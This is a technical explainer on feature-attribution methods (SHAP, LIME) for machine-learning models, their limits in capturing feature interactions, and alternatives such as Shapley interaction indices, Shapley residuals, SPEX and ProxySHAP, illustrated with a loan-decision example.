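# What SHAP and LIME Explanations Cannot Say, and What Other Explanations Add

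## How SHAP and LIME score features, and what people ask of a model

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past data to turn inputs into a number or a category. For each output, both methods give every input variable, or feature, a number for how much it raised or lowered that output. Researchers call the full list a feature attribution and each number an attribution score. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) appeared in 2016 and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the two most widely adopted techniques for interpreting models whose workings people cannot inspect directly.

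Lukassen and colleagues give "lag_1: +0.23, weekofyear: -0.15, holiday_count: +0.08" as a typical SHAP output for a model that forecasts a household's electricity use next week. These scores mean that last week's high consumption raises the forecast, the season lowers it, and a coming holiday raises it a little.

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) list feature scores like those from SHAP and LIME alongside counterfactual explanations, example-based explanations and simpler stand-in models. Critics of SHAP and LIME object to their limited expressiveness, where expressiveness means how many different model behaviours a type of explanation can tell apart. Both methods give only one number per feature, and critics argue that people who have to act on a model's output often need information that these numbers can't convey.

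### A loan application

A bank might use a model to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to default. The features are the entries on the application, such as annual income, loan amount and credit score. The prediction is the model's output, here a probability of default. The decision is what the bank does with that probability. Usually, it refuses applicants whose probability is above a threshold.

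A decision can differ from what the prediction alone would suggest. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that a bank may lend to someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. SHAP and LIME ordinarily explain the prediction, so reading their scores as reasons for refusing a loan requires a further inference.

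An attribution also requires a baseline to compare the applicant with, which is an input or set of inputs that stands for "nothing known about this person". In one case study, SHAP attributed an increase of roughly 2.5% in an applicant's estimated probability of default to the loan amount, and that increase is relative to the baseline. The baseline may be an average applicant, a row of zeros, or the whole file of past applicants, and a different baseline can give different scores.

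### How LIME fits a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, a method that works on any classifier without looking inside it. The paper starts from the idea that a model can be too complicated to summarise as a whole but still behave simply near a single input. LIME builds a small linear model of the classifier's behaviour near that input in five steps.

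1. Describe the input as a set of components that can be on or off. In a text these are words, present or deleted. In an image they are patches of similar pixels, shown or greyed out.
2. Perturb the input: switch off a random selection of components, and repeat this many times.
3. Query the model on every altered input and record its output.
4. Weight each altered input by its closeness to the original, so that near copies count for more than distant ones.
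5. Fit a linear model with few terms to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model, x the input to explain, and g a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models. The term L measures how badly g reproduces f near x. For linear explanations, L is the weighted squared error, the sum over all altered inputs z of πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))². The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows, and the width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity, and in the 2016 paper it forbids more than K non-zero coefficients. Since an exact search for the best K features would take too long, the procedure picks them with the Lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients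 to zero, and then refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 altered inputs, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

LIME's procedure for tabular data, such as a loan file, is less direct than its procedure for text, where it can simply delete words. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the tabular version. LIME divides the range of each feature into bins, by default at the quartiles of a training set. To create an artificial example, it picks a bin at random for each feature, draws a value from that bin, and records only whether the value is in the same bin as the applicant's. A score for income is therefore the estimated effect of having an income in the applicant's bin rather than in another bin. A reader could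 easily mistake it for the effect of earning an extra thousand a year.

Garreau and von Luxburg also checked LIME's scores on linear models, where the right answer is known. The average LIME coefficients are proportional to the model's true slopes, so the method does find the features that matter. The same formulas show that an unlucky choice of width can make an important feature's score disappear. If the width is very large, LIME approximates the entire model with one linear fit. If it is very small, only samples in the applicant's own bins carry any weight. Every component is "on" in all of those samples, so the regression can't estimate the effect of turning one off.

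Ribeiro and colleagues recognized some of LIME's limits from the start. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of image patches will explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest using the sampled inputs to measure fidelity, which is how accurately the explanation describes what the model does, and showing users the result.

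Their paper also contains a good argument for lists of scores. A text classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that for one message it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A short list of weighted words was enough to reveal this problem, which could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

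### How SHAP shares out a prediction

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a group among its members according to what each contributes. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Let the features arrive one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The average of that change over all possible orders is the feature's Shapley value:

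φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, S is a set of features added before feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

v(S) is difficult to define because most models cannot run on an incomplete application form. Someone has to decide what the output should be when, for example, only the income is known. Lundberg and Lee define it as a conditional expectation, v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S], which is the average prediction over all inputs that share the applicant's values for the features in S. If S contains only income, v(S) is the average estimate for people with that income. If S is empty, v(S) is the average estimate for everybody, and the scores start from this baseline.

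Such averages are hard to compute because few people in any dataset match an applicant on eight or nine features at once. Lundberg and Lee therefore allow two shortcuts. The first is to assume that the features are independent and fill in the absent ones with values drawn from the data, regardless of the known values. The second is to assume also that the model is linear and fill in averages. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the conditional and fill-in versions agree only when the features are mutually independent, which income and loan amount rarely are.

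For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times its value minus the average value. If each extra thousand borrowed adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimated risk, and the applicant wants 20 thousand more than the average borrower, the loan amount scores +2 percentage points.

Elsewhere the work grows quickly. Each additional feature doubles the number of sets S, and with 20 features there are over a million. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose remedy, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with other settings. They noticed that LIME's linear explanation already has the same form as a list of Shapley values, a constant plus one term per feature, and that its weights and penalty were heuristic choices. Drop the penalty, give an altered input with s features switched on the weight

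(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M, and the regression returns the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when no feature is on and when all are. That forces the fit to pass exactly through the baseline output and through the prediction to be explained. LIME's own weights impose no such condition.

### One small model, scored by both methods

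Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a model with three features, each either 0 or 1:

Y = A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3

The letters have no meaning in the paper, but they could stand for entries on a loan file: A1 for a salaried job, A2 for a home, A3 for a long credit history, and Y for the applicant's score, where higher is better. The job and the home each add one point. The credit history adds nothing alone, but it adds ten points alongside the job and another ten alongside the home. An applicant who has all three gets 22 points. The baseline applicant has none of them and gets 0.

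With three features there are six orders of arrival, and the whole calculation fits in a table.

| Order of arrival | Change from A1 | Change from A2 | Change from A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A1, A3, A2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A2, A1, A3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A2, A3, A1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A3, A1, A2 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A3, A2, A1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 6 | 10 |

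In the top row, the credit history comes last, after the job and the home, and adds 20. In the bottom two rows, it comes first and adds nothing. Its score of 10 averages contributions that differ this much.

The simplest version of the regression uses all eight on/off combinations, with equal weights and no penalty. Each coefficient is then the average output of the four combinations with the feature minus the average of the four without it. This gives 9 − 3 = 6 for both A1 and A2, and 11 − 1 = 10 for A3, which match the Shapley values. But the intercept is −5, so the fitted model predicts −5 + 6 + 6 + 10 = 17 for an applicant whose actual score is 22. The prediction is off because the regression spreads its errors over all eight combinations and gives no extra weight to the applicant's own.

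The two sets of scores match partly because no term in Y combines more than two features. If Y also included the term A1·A2·A3, the Shapley value would give each of the three features a third of that term, while the equal-weight regression would give each a quarter.

LIME also gives more weight to inputs closer to the applicant. If each feature switched off halves a combination's weight, which is a mild preference for close inputs, the scores become about 7.7, 7.7 and 13.3, and the fitted model now predicts 19.8. As the preference grows stronger, the scores approach 11, 11 and 20, which are the points the applicant would lose by giving up each feature while keeping the other two. Those scores add up to 42, nearly twice the output. The scores change only because the neighbourhood's width does, since the model and the applicant stay the same. Kernel SHAP doesn't let the user set this width.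 With three features, it weights the six middle combinations equally, fits the two ends exactly, and gives scores of 6, 6 and 10 with an intercept of 0.

### The properties behind the Shapley value

The usual defence of averaging over orders is that the Shapley value is the only rule with certain properties, or axioms, that a fair division ought to have. Four of them are easy to state.

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. In the example, 6 + 6 + 10 = 22 − 0. LIME does not guarantee this.
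- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference in every combination of the others get the same score.
- Zero score: a feature that never changes the output, in any combination, gets zero. Game theorists call such a player a dummy.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two models, its scores are the sums of theirs.

These four axioms determine the scores in the example without a table of orders. By linearity, Y can be scored term by term. The term A1 gives one point to A1 and, by the zero-score property, nothing to the others. The term A2 likewise gives one point to A2. In the term 10·A1·A3, A2 plays no part and scores zero, while A1 and A3 are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares and completeness makes each share 5. The term 10·A2·A3 works the same way. In total, A1 and A2 each score 1 + 5 = 6, and A3 scores 5 + 5 = 10. Any function of on/off features is a sum of products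 like these, so the axioms determine the scores for every such function.

The derivation also shows that part of the result is convention. An applicant who loses either the job or the credit history loses all ten points of the term that joins them. Five of the ten are assigned to the job only because of the symmetry requirement, and no experiment on the model would reveal that split.

Lundberg and Lee argued for uniqueness differently, claiming that three properties are enough, but their proof has a gap. The first property, local accuracy, is another name for completeness. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the input. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features. Their proof builds on a theorem about games that Peyton Young proved in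 1985. That theorem also requires symmetry, but they argued that consistency already implies it.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample to the 2017 claim that three properties determine the Shapley value without a separate symmetry condition. The counterexample removes features in one fixed order and scores each by the resulting drop in output. This rule satisfies all three properties, but if two features yield 1 each alone and 3 together, the first one removed scores 2 and the other scores 1, although the two are interchangeable. This refutes the claim about how the Shapley value can be derived, not the value itself. The repaired theorem restores symmetry and applies both symmetry and consistency only to features present in the input. The thesis also corrects the weights in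 the 2017 formula, which produces scores that do not always add up to the prediction when a feature is absent. A student thesis would normally be weak support for overturning a claim in such a heavily cited paper, but here anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

Uniqueness theorems apply only after v(S) has been chosen and don't determine how to choose it, so they establish less than people sometimes assume. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually makes little sense, because choosing a method means choosing axioms. The disagreement can be substantial. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A list of scores can also satisfy every axiom without answering the person's question.

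### What people ask

Much of the thinking about what people want to know when they ask for an explanation goes back to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation that was published in a journal in 2019. *Explainable AI* (Miller and colleagues, 2017) singles out what may be the survey's most important result, that why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks "Why P?" nearly always means "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what the person had expected. People often leave the foil unstated.

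A refused applicant may be asking why the bank refused instead of approving, why it refused her and not her neighbour, or why it refused instead of offering a smaller sum. These questions have different answers, but the prediction is the same in all three cases, and so are the SHAP scores if the baseline stays the same. Using the neighbour as the baseline would build the second comparison into the scores. A contrast can also make explaining easier, because the explainer only needs to know where the two cases differ and can leave out most of the causes. Miller's survey, as summarised in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020), also found that people select only one or two causes and that explaining is a conversation fitted to what the listener already believes.

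In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) drew up a list of questions that users might ask about a model and used it in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM. The questions fall into nine categories. Three cover the training data, the output and how well the model performs. The other six are How (the model's overall logic), Why, Why not, What if, How to be that (what would have to change to get a different prediction) and How to still be this (what could change without altering the prediction).

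Liao and colleagues also matched types of explanation to these categories. They matched local feature importance, the family that includes SHAP and LIME, only to Why, and explanations by counterfactual features to Why, Why not and How to be that. This gives the critics limited support, because the matching records what each type of explanation can address in principle. Liao and colleagues derived it from the technical literature and had four further experts review it, but they did not test whether the answers helped users. In a follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues based a design procedure on the matching and demonstrated it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

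For the loan, the questions are roughly as follows, each with the type of explanation people use to answer it. Two of the questions, about features that act together and about causes in the world, have no category of their own among the nine.

- Why this output? A feature attribution gives each feature one score for its influence on the estimated risk.
- Why not another? A contrastive explanation picks out only those differences between the actual case and the foil that account for the different results.
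- What if one feature changed, say the loan amount? A what-if explanation runs the model again over a range of values for that feature and shows the predictions that result.
- How could I get another decision? A counterfactual explanation is a set of changes to the input that would have produced a different decision. When the person could actually make those changes, the term is recourse: an applicant can ask for a smaller loan but cannot become younger.
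- What guarantees this decision? A sufficient condition is a set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are, always or with a stated probability.
- Which features act together? An interaction score measures the part of the joint effect of several features that is not the sum of their separate effects, such as the ten points that need both A1 and A3.
- What causes the outcome in the world? A causal explanation estimates how default itself would change if someone intervened on income or debt, and it rests on assumptions about how the data came about. Fernández-Loría and colleagues warn that knowing which inputs drive a system's decision does not by itself reveal anything about causes outside the system.
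- What has the model learned? A concept explanation measures how far the output depends on an idea that people have a name for, such as financial distress, even if no single feature records it. A mechanistic explanation traces the computation inside the model that leads from input to output.
- From which data did it learn this? An example-based explanation points to particular cases, either past applicants who resemble this one or training records without which the prediction would have been different.

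## What one score per feature leaves out

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use three small decision rules to argue that a list of scores cannot capture how features affect a decision. The bank approves the same loan applicant under all three rules, and her Shapley values are identical. But the same change to her details can lead to different decisions depending on the rule.

The applicant has a salaried job (A1), a home (A2) and a long credit history (A3), as in the example above, and the baseline applicant has none of them. The output is now the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. SHAP can score a decision as easily as a probability, because the Shapley formula works for any number that depends on the features.

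### Three decisions with the same scores

- "A1 or A2": the bank approves anyone with a job or a home. This is the result if it takes the earlier model, Y = A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3, and approves everyone with at least one point.
- "A1 and A2": the bank approves only applicants who have both.
- The fragile rule: the bank approves applicants who have only a job, only a home, or all three features, and refuses everyone else. As a formula, this is A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3. An applicant with all three features loses the approval if any one of them changes.

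| Features the applicant has | "A1 or A2" | "A1 and A2" | Fragile rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1, A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A1, A3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2, A3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Equal-weight linear fit | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 |

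Under "A1 or A2", whichever of the job and the home is added first turns the refusal into an approval, and adding the other then changes nothing. Each is added before the other in three of the six orders, so each scores 0.5. Under "A1 and A2", the later of the two turns the refusal into an approval. Each is the later one in three of the six orders, so each again scores 0.5. Under the fragile rule, adding the credit history turns a refusal into an approval in two orders, turns an approval into a refusal in two others, and changes nothing in the two where it is added first, so its score averages zero.

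If the applicant loses her job, she keeps the loan under "or" and loses it under "and". Under "and", she would also lose the loan if she lost her credit history, even though that feature has a score of zero. The zero-score property works in only one direction, so a feature with a score of zero may still reverse the decision.

The equal-weight linear fit, the simplest version of LIME's regression, does slightly better. Under the fragile rule, the average output is 0.25 with the credit history and 0.5 without it, so the credit history's coefficient is −0.25, which distinguishes this rule from the other two. But the fit gives "or" and "and" the same coefficients. Only their intercepts differ, 0.25 for "or" and −0.25 for "and", and few people read an intercept as part of an explanation.

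LIME gives more weight to inputs close to the applicant, and this changes which rules get the same scores. If a combination's weight halves for each feature switched off, "and" gets scores of about 0.67, 0.67 and 0, while "or" gets 0.33, 0.33 and 0. These scores distinguish "and" from "or", but the fragile rule now gets the same scores as "or".

No bank would adopt the fragile rule, but such collisions also happen among more reasonable rules. Suppose a bank insists that having a job, a home or a credit history can never hurt an applicant. Then 18 possible rules refuse the baseline applicant and approve the one with all three features, but they produce only ten different lists of Shapley values. Only the three rules that use a single feature have a list that no other rule shares. The rules that require all three features, at least two, or at least one all give 1/3 to each feature. "A job,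 or both a home and a credit history" gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and so does "a job, plus either a home or a credit history". In general, swapping every "and" in such a rule for an "or", and every "or" for an "and", leaves the Shapley values unchanged.

### How much the scores discard

Different models can get the same scores because a feature attribution has fewer numbers than the behaviour it summarises. If each of d features can be present or absent, there are 2^d combinations. When the baseline output is zero, describing the model's behaviour takes 2^d − 1 numbers, one for each other combination, but a feature attribution keeps only d. It reduces seven numbers to three for a model with three features, and 1,023 to ten for a model with ten features, which loses 1,013 dimensions.

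Each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, so at d = 10 there is a 1,013-dimensional space of changes to the model that leave every score the same. These changes are exactly what the scores lose. One of them turns one of the rules above into another. The function A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 equals 1 when the applicant has exactly one of the job and the home, and 0 otherwise. Each of the two features gets 1 from its own term and −1 as its half of the joint term, so both score zero. Adding this function to "A1 and A2" gives "A1 or A2", so those two rules have the same scores. The same count applies to any method that calculates one number per feature as a weighted sum of outputs, and better weights can only change which information the method discards.

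Fernández-Loría and colleagues blame averaging. A decision may have several separate explanations, and an attribution merges them into one list by averaging over the orders in which features are added. They ask why this average should matter to someone who wants to understand a decision, since no applicant acquires her features in six different orders. They also found equal scores for different decisions in real data from the lending platform Lending Club.

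Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026) also argue in *ProToMEx* that a ranking of features doesn't show which features belong to the same reason. A bank might refuse one applicant for low income combined with high debt, and another for an unstable employment history. If an applicant has all three problems, the ranking lists them together without showing whether they form one reason or two. Their method groups feature values that tend to occur together under the same decision, and presents each group as a possible reason. They report fidelity comparable to that of SHAP and LIME. Each group is only a candidate reason, though, because values can occur together even if the model's decision doesn't depend on the combination.

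### When the loss matters

Every readable summary loses information, and a table of 1,023 outputs would help nobody, so the count alone is a weak argument against SHAP and LIME. The loss matters only when a person's question depends on the information that the method discarded.

If each feature adds a fixed amount whatever the other features are, d numbers describe the model's behaviour on all 2^d combinations. Suppose a bank gives one point for a job and one for a home, and nothing else counts. The scores for the prediction are 1, 1 and 0. A reader who also knows the baseline and the approval threshold can work out every decision. With a threshold of one point, the bank approves anyone who has a job or a home, and with a threshold of two, it approves only people who have both. The reader couldn't work this out from the scores for the decision, which are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 with either threshold.

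Even if the bank publishes its threshold, scores for the prediction can be misleading about the decision. In the earlier model Y, credit history has the highest score for the prediction, 10 points, but no effect on the decision, because it adds points only for applicants with a job or a home, whom the bank would approve anyway. Scoring the prediction works well for additive models, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether the model is additive.

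Many useful questions don't depend on how features combine. When LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting" to recognise atheist messages, the developers needed to know only that the classifier was using an irrelevant word. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that importance scores have advantages for explaining predictions, and say that their argument is not a criticism of methods that weren't designed to explain decisions.

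SHAP scores can hide discrimination from an auditor. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an invented admissions rule that uses only gender g and department d. Gender is −1 for men and 1 otherwise, the two departments are −1 and 1, and the university admits an applicant if g + d − 2gd is above zero. A woman applying to department 1 gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the university refuses her. A man applying to the same department gets −1 + 1 + 2 = 2, so it admits him. If both features average zero and are independent of each other, the SHAP scores for the woman's result are 0 for gender and 0 for department. An auditor who checked only whether gender had a large score would pass this rule. The example is contrived, as the paper acknowledges, but a real auditor could make the same mistake.

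### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Shapley's approach also offers a repair: keep the averaging, but give scores to groups of features as well as to single ones. For a pair i and j, start with some set T of other features already present and calculate

Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the effect of adding both features minus the effects of adding each one separately. It is zero if the two contribute independently. For a larger group S, the same idea gives a sum over all subsets L of S, with alternating signs:

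Δ_S(T) = Σ over L in S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L)

The Shapley interaction index averages these differences over all sets T that contain no member of S:

I(S) = Σ over T of [ |T|! · (M − |T| − |S|)! / (M − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ_S(T)

M is again the number of features. If S contains one feature, the formula reduces to the ordinary Shapley value. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats this index as one of a family that use the same differences Δ but weight them differently. The Banzhaf index, also in this family, weights all sets T equally. For single features, it gives the same numbers as the equal-weight linear fit.

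For the job and the home, the set T is either empty or contains only the credit history, and each case has weight ½. Under "or", both differences are 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the pair scores −1. Under "and", both are 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so the pair scores +1. Under the fragile rule, the difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 without the credit history and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 with it, so the pair scores the average, −0.5.

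| Shapley interaction index | "A1 or A2" | "A1 and A2" | Fragile rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| A1 and A3 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A2 and A3 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

The pair scores distinguish all three rules. A negative score means the features can stand in for each other, so having both adds less than the sum of their separate effects. A positive score means having both adds more than that sum. In the fragile rule, credit history has a score of zero alone but nonzero scores in both its pairs, so a reader would have reason not to dismiss it.

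Pair scores are only a partial repair because they are averages too. Take the rule "any two of the three". For the job and the home, the difference is +1 without the credit history, when both are needed, and −1 with it, when either one is enough. These average to a pair score of 0, and the other two pairs also score 0. The rule's single scores are a third each. A model that averages the three features has the same single and pair scores. Only the score for the whole trio, which is −2 for the rule and 0 for the average, distinguishes the two. At ten features, the 45 pair scores and ten single scores together keep 55 of the 1,023 dimensions.

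### Choosing an interaction index

Scores from the Shapley interaction index also need not add up to the model's output. In the earlier model Y, the three features score 6, 6 and 10, and the two pairs with a joint term score 10 each. The total is 42 for an output of 22, because each joint term is already split equally between the scores of its two features. A reader who expects the scores to sum to the output will count the joint effects twice.

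Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar's *Faith-Shap* (2022) avoids this by treating interaction scores as a best fit. Given a maximum group size, it finds the scores for all groups up to that size whose sums come closest to the model's outputs across all combinations of features. The fit uses the Kernel SHAP weights, so it must be exact for the baseline and the actual input. With a maximum size of one, it returns the Shapley values. With a maximum size of two, it recovers Y's terms: 1 for the job, 1 for the home, 0 for the credit history and 10 for each of the two joint terms, which add up to 22.

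The four axioms behind the Shapley value, when extended to groups of features, allow several such indices. *Faith-Shap* proves that only one of these is also a best fit of this kind. A competing index, Shapley–Taylor, also satisfies completeness. When groups are limited to pairs, it gives each single feature the output change it causes when added first, and assigns the rest to the pairs.

For the fragile rule, Faith-Shap gives the job and the credit history a pair score of 0.5, while Shapley–Taylor gives them 0, because the two indices distribute the rule's three-way term differently among the pairs. Faith-Shap's fit reproduces the decisions for "none" and "all three" but misses each of the other six combinations by 0.5, which is no better than guessing halfway between approval and refusal. A user who checks these errors can see that pairs are not enough to describe the rule.

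### Warnings that need fewer numbers

Ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a reader may prefer a short list with warnings on the scores that need caution.

Kumar and colleagues developed Shapley residuals for this purpose. They treat the combinations of features as the corners of a cube in d dimensions, with an edge wherever adding one feature leads from one corner to another. Each edge is labeled with the resulting change in output. If a feature always changes the output by the same amount, that amount is its score. Otherwise, a least-squares calculation finds the function on the corners whose changes along the edges come closest to the feature's changes. The feature's Shapley value is this function's value at the corner with all features minus its value at the corner with none. The residual is the difference between the feature's changes and the function's changes.

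A feature with a residual of zero does not interact with any other feature. Kumar and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, where the features are independent and average zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), both models output 3 and every feature scores 1. In the first model, all the residuals are zero. In the second, the residual is zero for x₁ but not for x₂ or x₃. The residual for x₂ and x₃ as a pair is also zero, so they interact only with each other.

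Kumar and colleagues use the length of the residual, scaled for easier comparison, as a warning against taking a score at face value. The length doesn't show what kind of interaction is involved. The job's residual has the same length under "A1 or A2" as under "A1 and A2", and only the signs of its entries differ. In both cases, it is half as long as the vector of the job's own output changes. The exact calculation also requires the output for every combination of features. With ten features, the cube has 1,024 corners and 5,120 edges, and each further feature more than doubles the work.

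Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, replace the single score with four numbers per feature. They object that one number mixes a feature's direct influence with its non-linearity and its interactions. Their four numbers come from the derivatives of the model's output:

- Impact is the average size of the slope with respect to the feature.
- Volatility is how much that slope varies from one input to another.
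- Non-linearity is the average size of the feature's own second derivative.
- Interaction is the sum of the average sizes of its mixed second derivatives with every other feature, which measure how far the feature's slope changes when another feature changes.

On a dataset of California house prices, impact had a correlation of 0.96 with average absolute SHAP scores, so the other three numbers supplement roughly the same measure of importance. In a synthetic loan dataset with one planted interaction, a well-fitted network showed high interaction only for the two features involved. However, the method has a narrower use than SHAP because it needs a model with derivatives, and its four numbers are averages over a dataset, so they describe the model's general behaviour and not one applicant's result. Calculating the mixed derivatives for each input also takes time proportional to the square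 of the number of features, which Najafi and colleagues concede can be impossible for large models.

### Finding interactions among hundreds of features

The problem is larger for language models. A prompt or a film review may contain hundreds of words, and even 100 words form about 79 million groups of up to five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier interaction methods scaled to only about 20 features.

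One example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word one score assign positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, though neither word is praise. If only "never" is masked, the model's prediction changes from positive to negative. SPEX reports the two words as an interaction.

SPEX relies on sparsity, the observation that most possible interactions have almost no effect. It writes the model's output as a sum of simple functions, each multiplied by a coefficient. Each function belongs to a group of words and equals +1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of them remain unmasked. To find the few groups with large coefficients without trying them all, SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. Each large coefficient leaves a pattern in the model's outputs,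 which SPEX decodes to identify the words in the group.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about long texts. They randomly masked each input in 10,000 ways and measured fidelity as the share of the resulting variation in the model's output that an explanation reproduced. On long inputs, SPEX improved fidelity by up to about 20% over one-score methods. In one example with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

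Kang and colleagues also examined an error by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the highest scores for contributing to the error. SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the original puzzle too closely. The four-way interaction fits that explanation better than the two high scores for "trolley" do, but doesn't prove it.

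SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many. It uses the fact that large interactions tend to come with their smaller parts. If three words matter together, for example, the pairs among them usually matter too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, over 80% of the immediate subsets of the strongest interactions were themselves among the strongest. Boosted decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on masked inputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients preserved almost all of the fidelity.

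Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the Lasso, which gives one coefficient per feature. Butler and colleagues also cite earlier results in which SHAP did worse than a constant guess on this measure. That test puts SHAP at a disadvantage because it uses random masks that typically hide about half the input, while Kernel SHAP gives most weight to inputs that are nearly complete or nearly empty. The Lasso is a fairer comparison because it learns from the same random masks as ProxySPEX. The Lasso also beat or matched SPEX at finding influential features on three of the four datasets when both had a limited number of model calls (about 5,300 for an input of 100 features), which shows that an interaction method with too little data can do worse than one score per feature.

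Two papers support the assumption of sparsity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's output on all masked versions of an input. That can still be a long list. With ten masked units, 3% of the 1,024 possible groups is about 31 interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) sets out conditions under which interactions should be sparse. The model must not rely on interactions among very many inputs, and its average response must not fall too sharply as more of the input is masked. The paper found the expected sparsity in several open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. These are small compared with the leading models of 2026, so there is less evidence for the largest systems.

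Thies and colleagues extended the use of trees in ProxySHAP, which estimates the Shapley, Banzhaf and related interaction indices and scales to more than 1,000 features. In tests on 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an older regression method, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models in the tabular tests were built from trees, which could favour a method that approximates them with trees, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on other kinds of model.

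Their analysis also shows why larger interactions still require many model calls. ProxySHAP can correct for the difference between the trees and the real model, but the variance of that correction grows with n^(k−1) divided by the number of model calls, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest interaction. With 100 features, keeping the variance low takes far more than 100 calls for pairs and far more than 10,000 for groups of three. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. Without it, the method is faster, but its scores describe the trees and may differ from those of the model.

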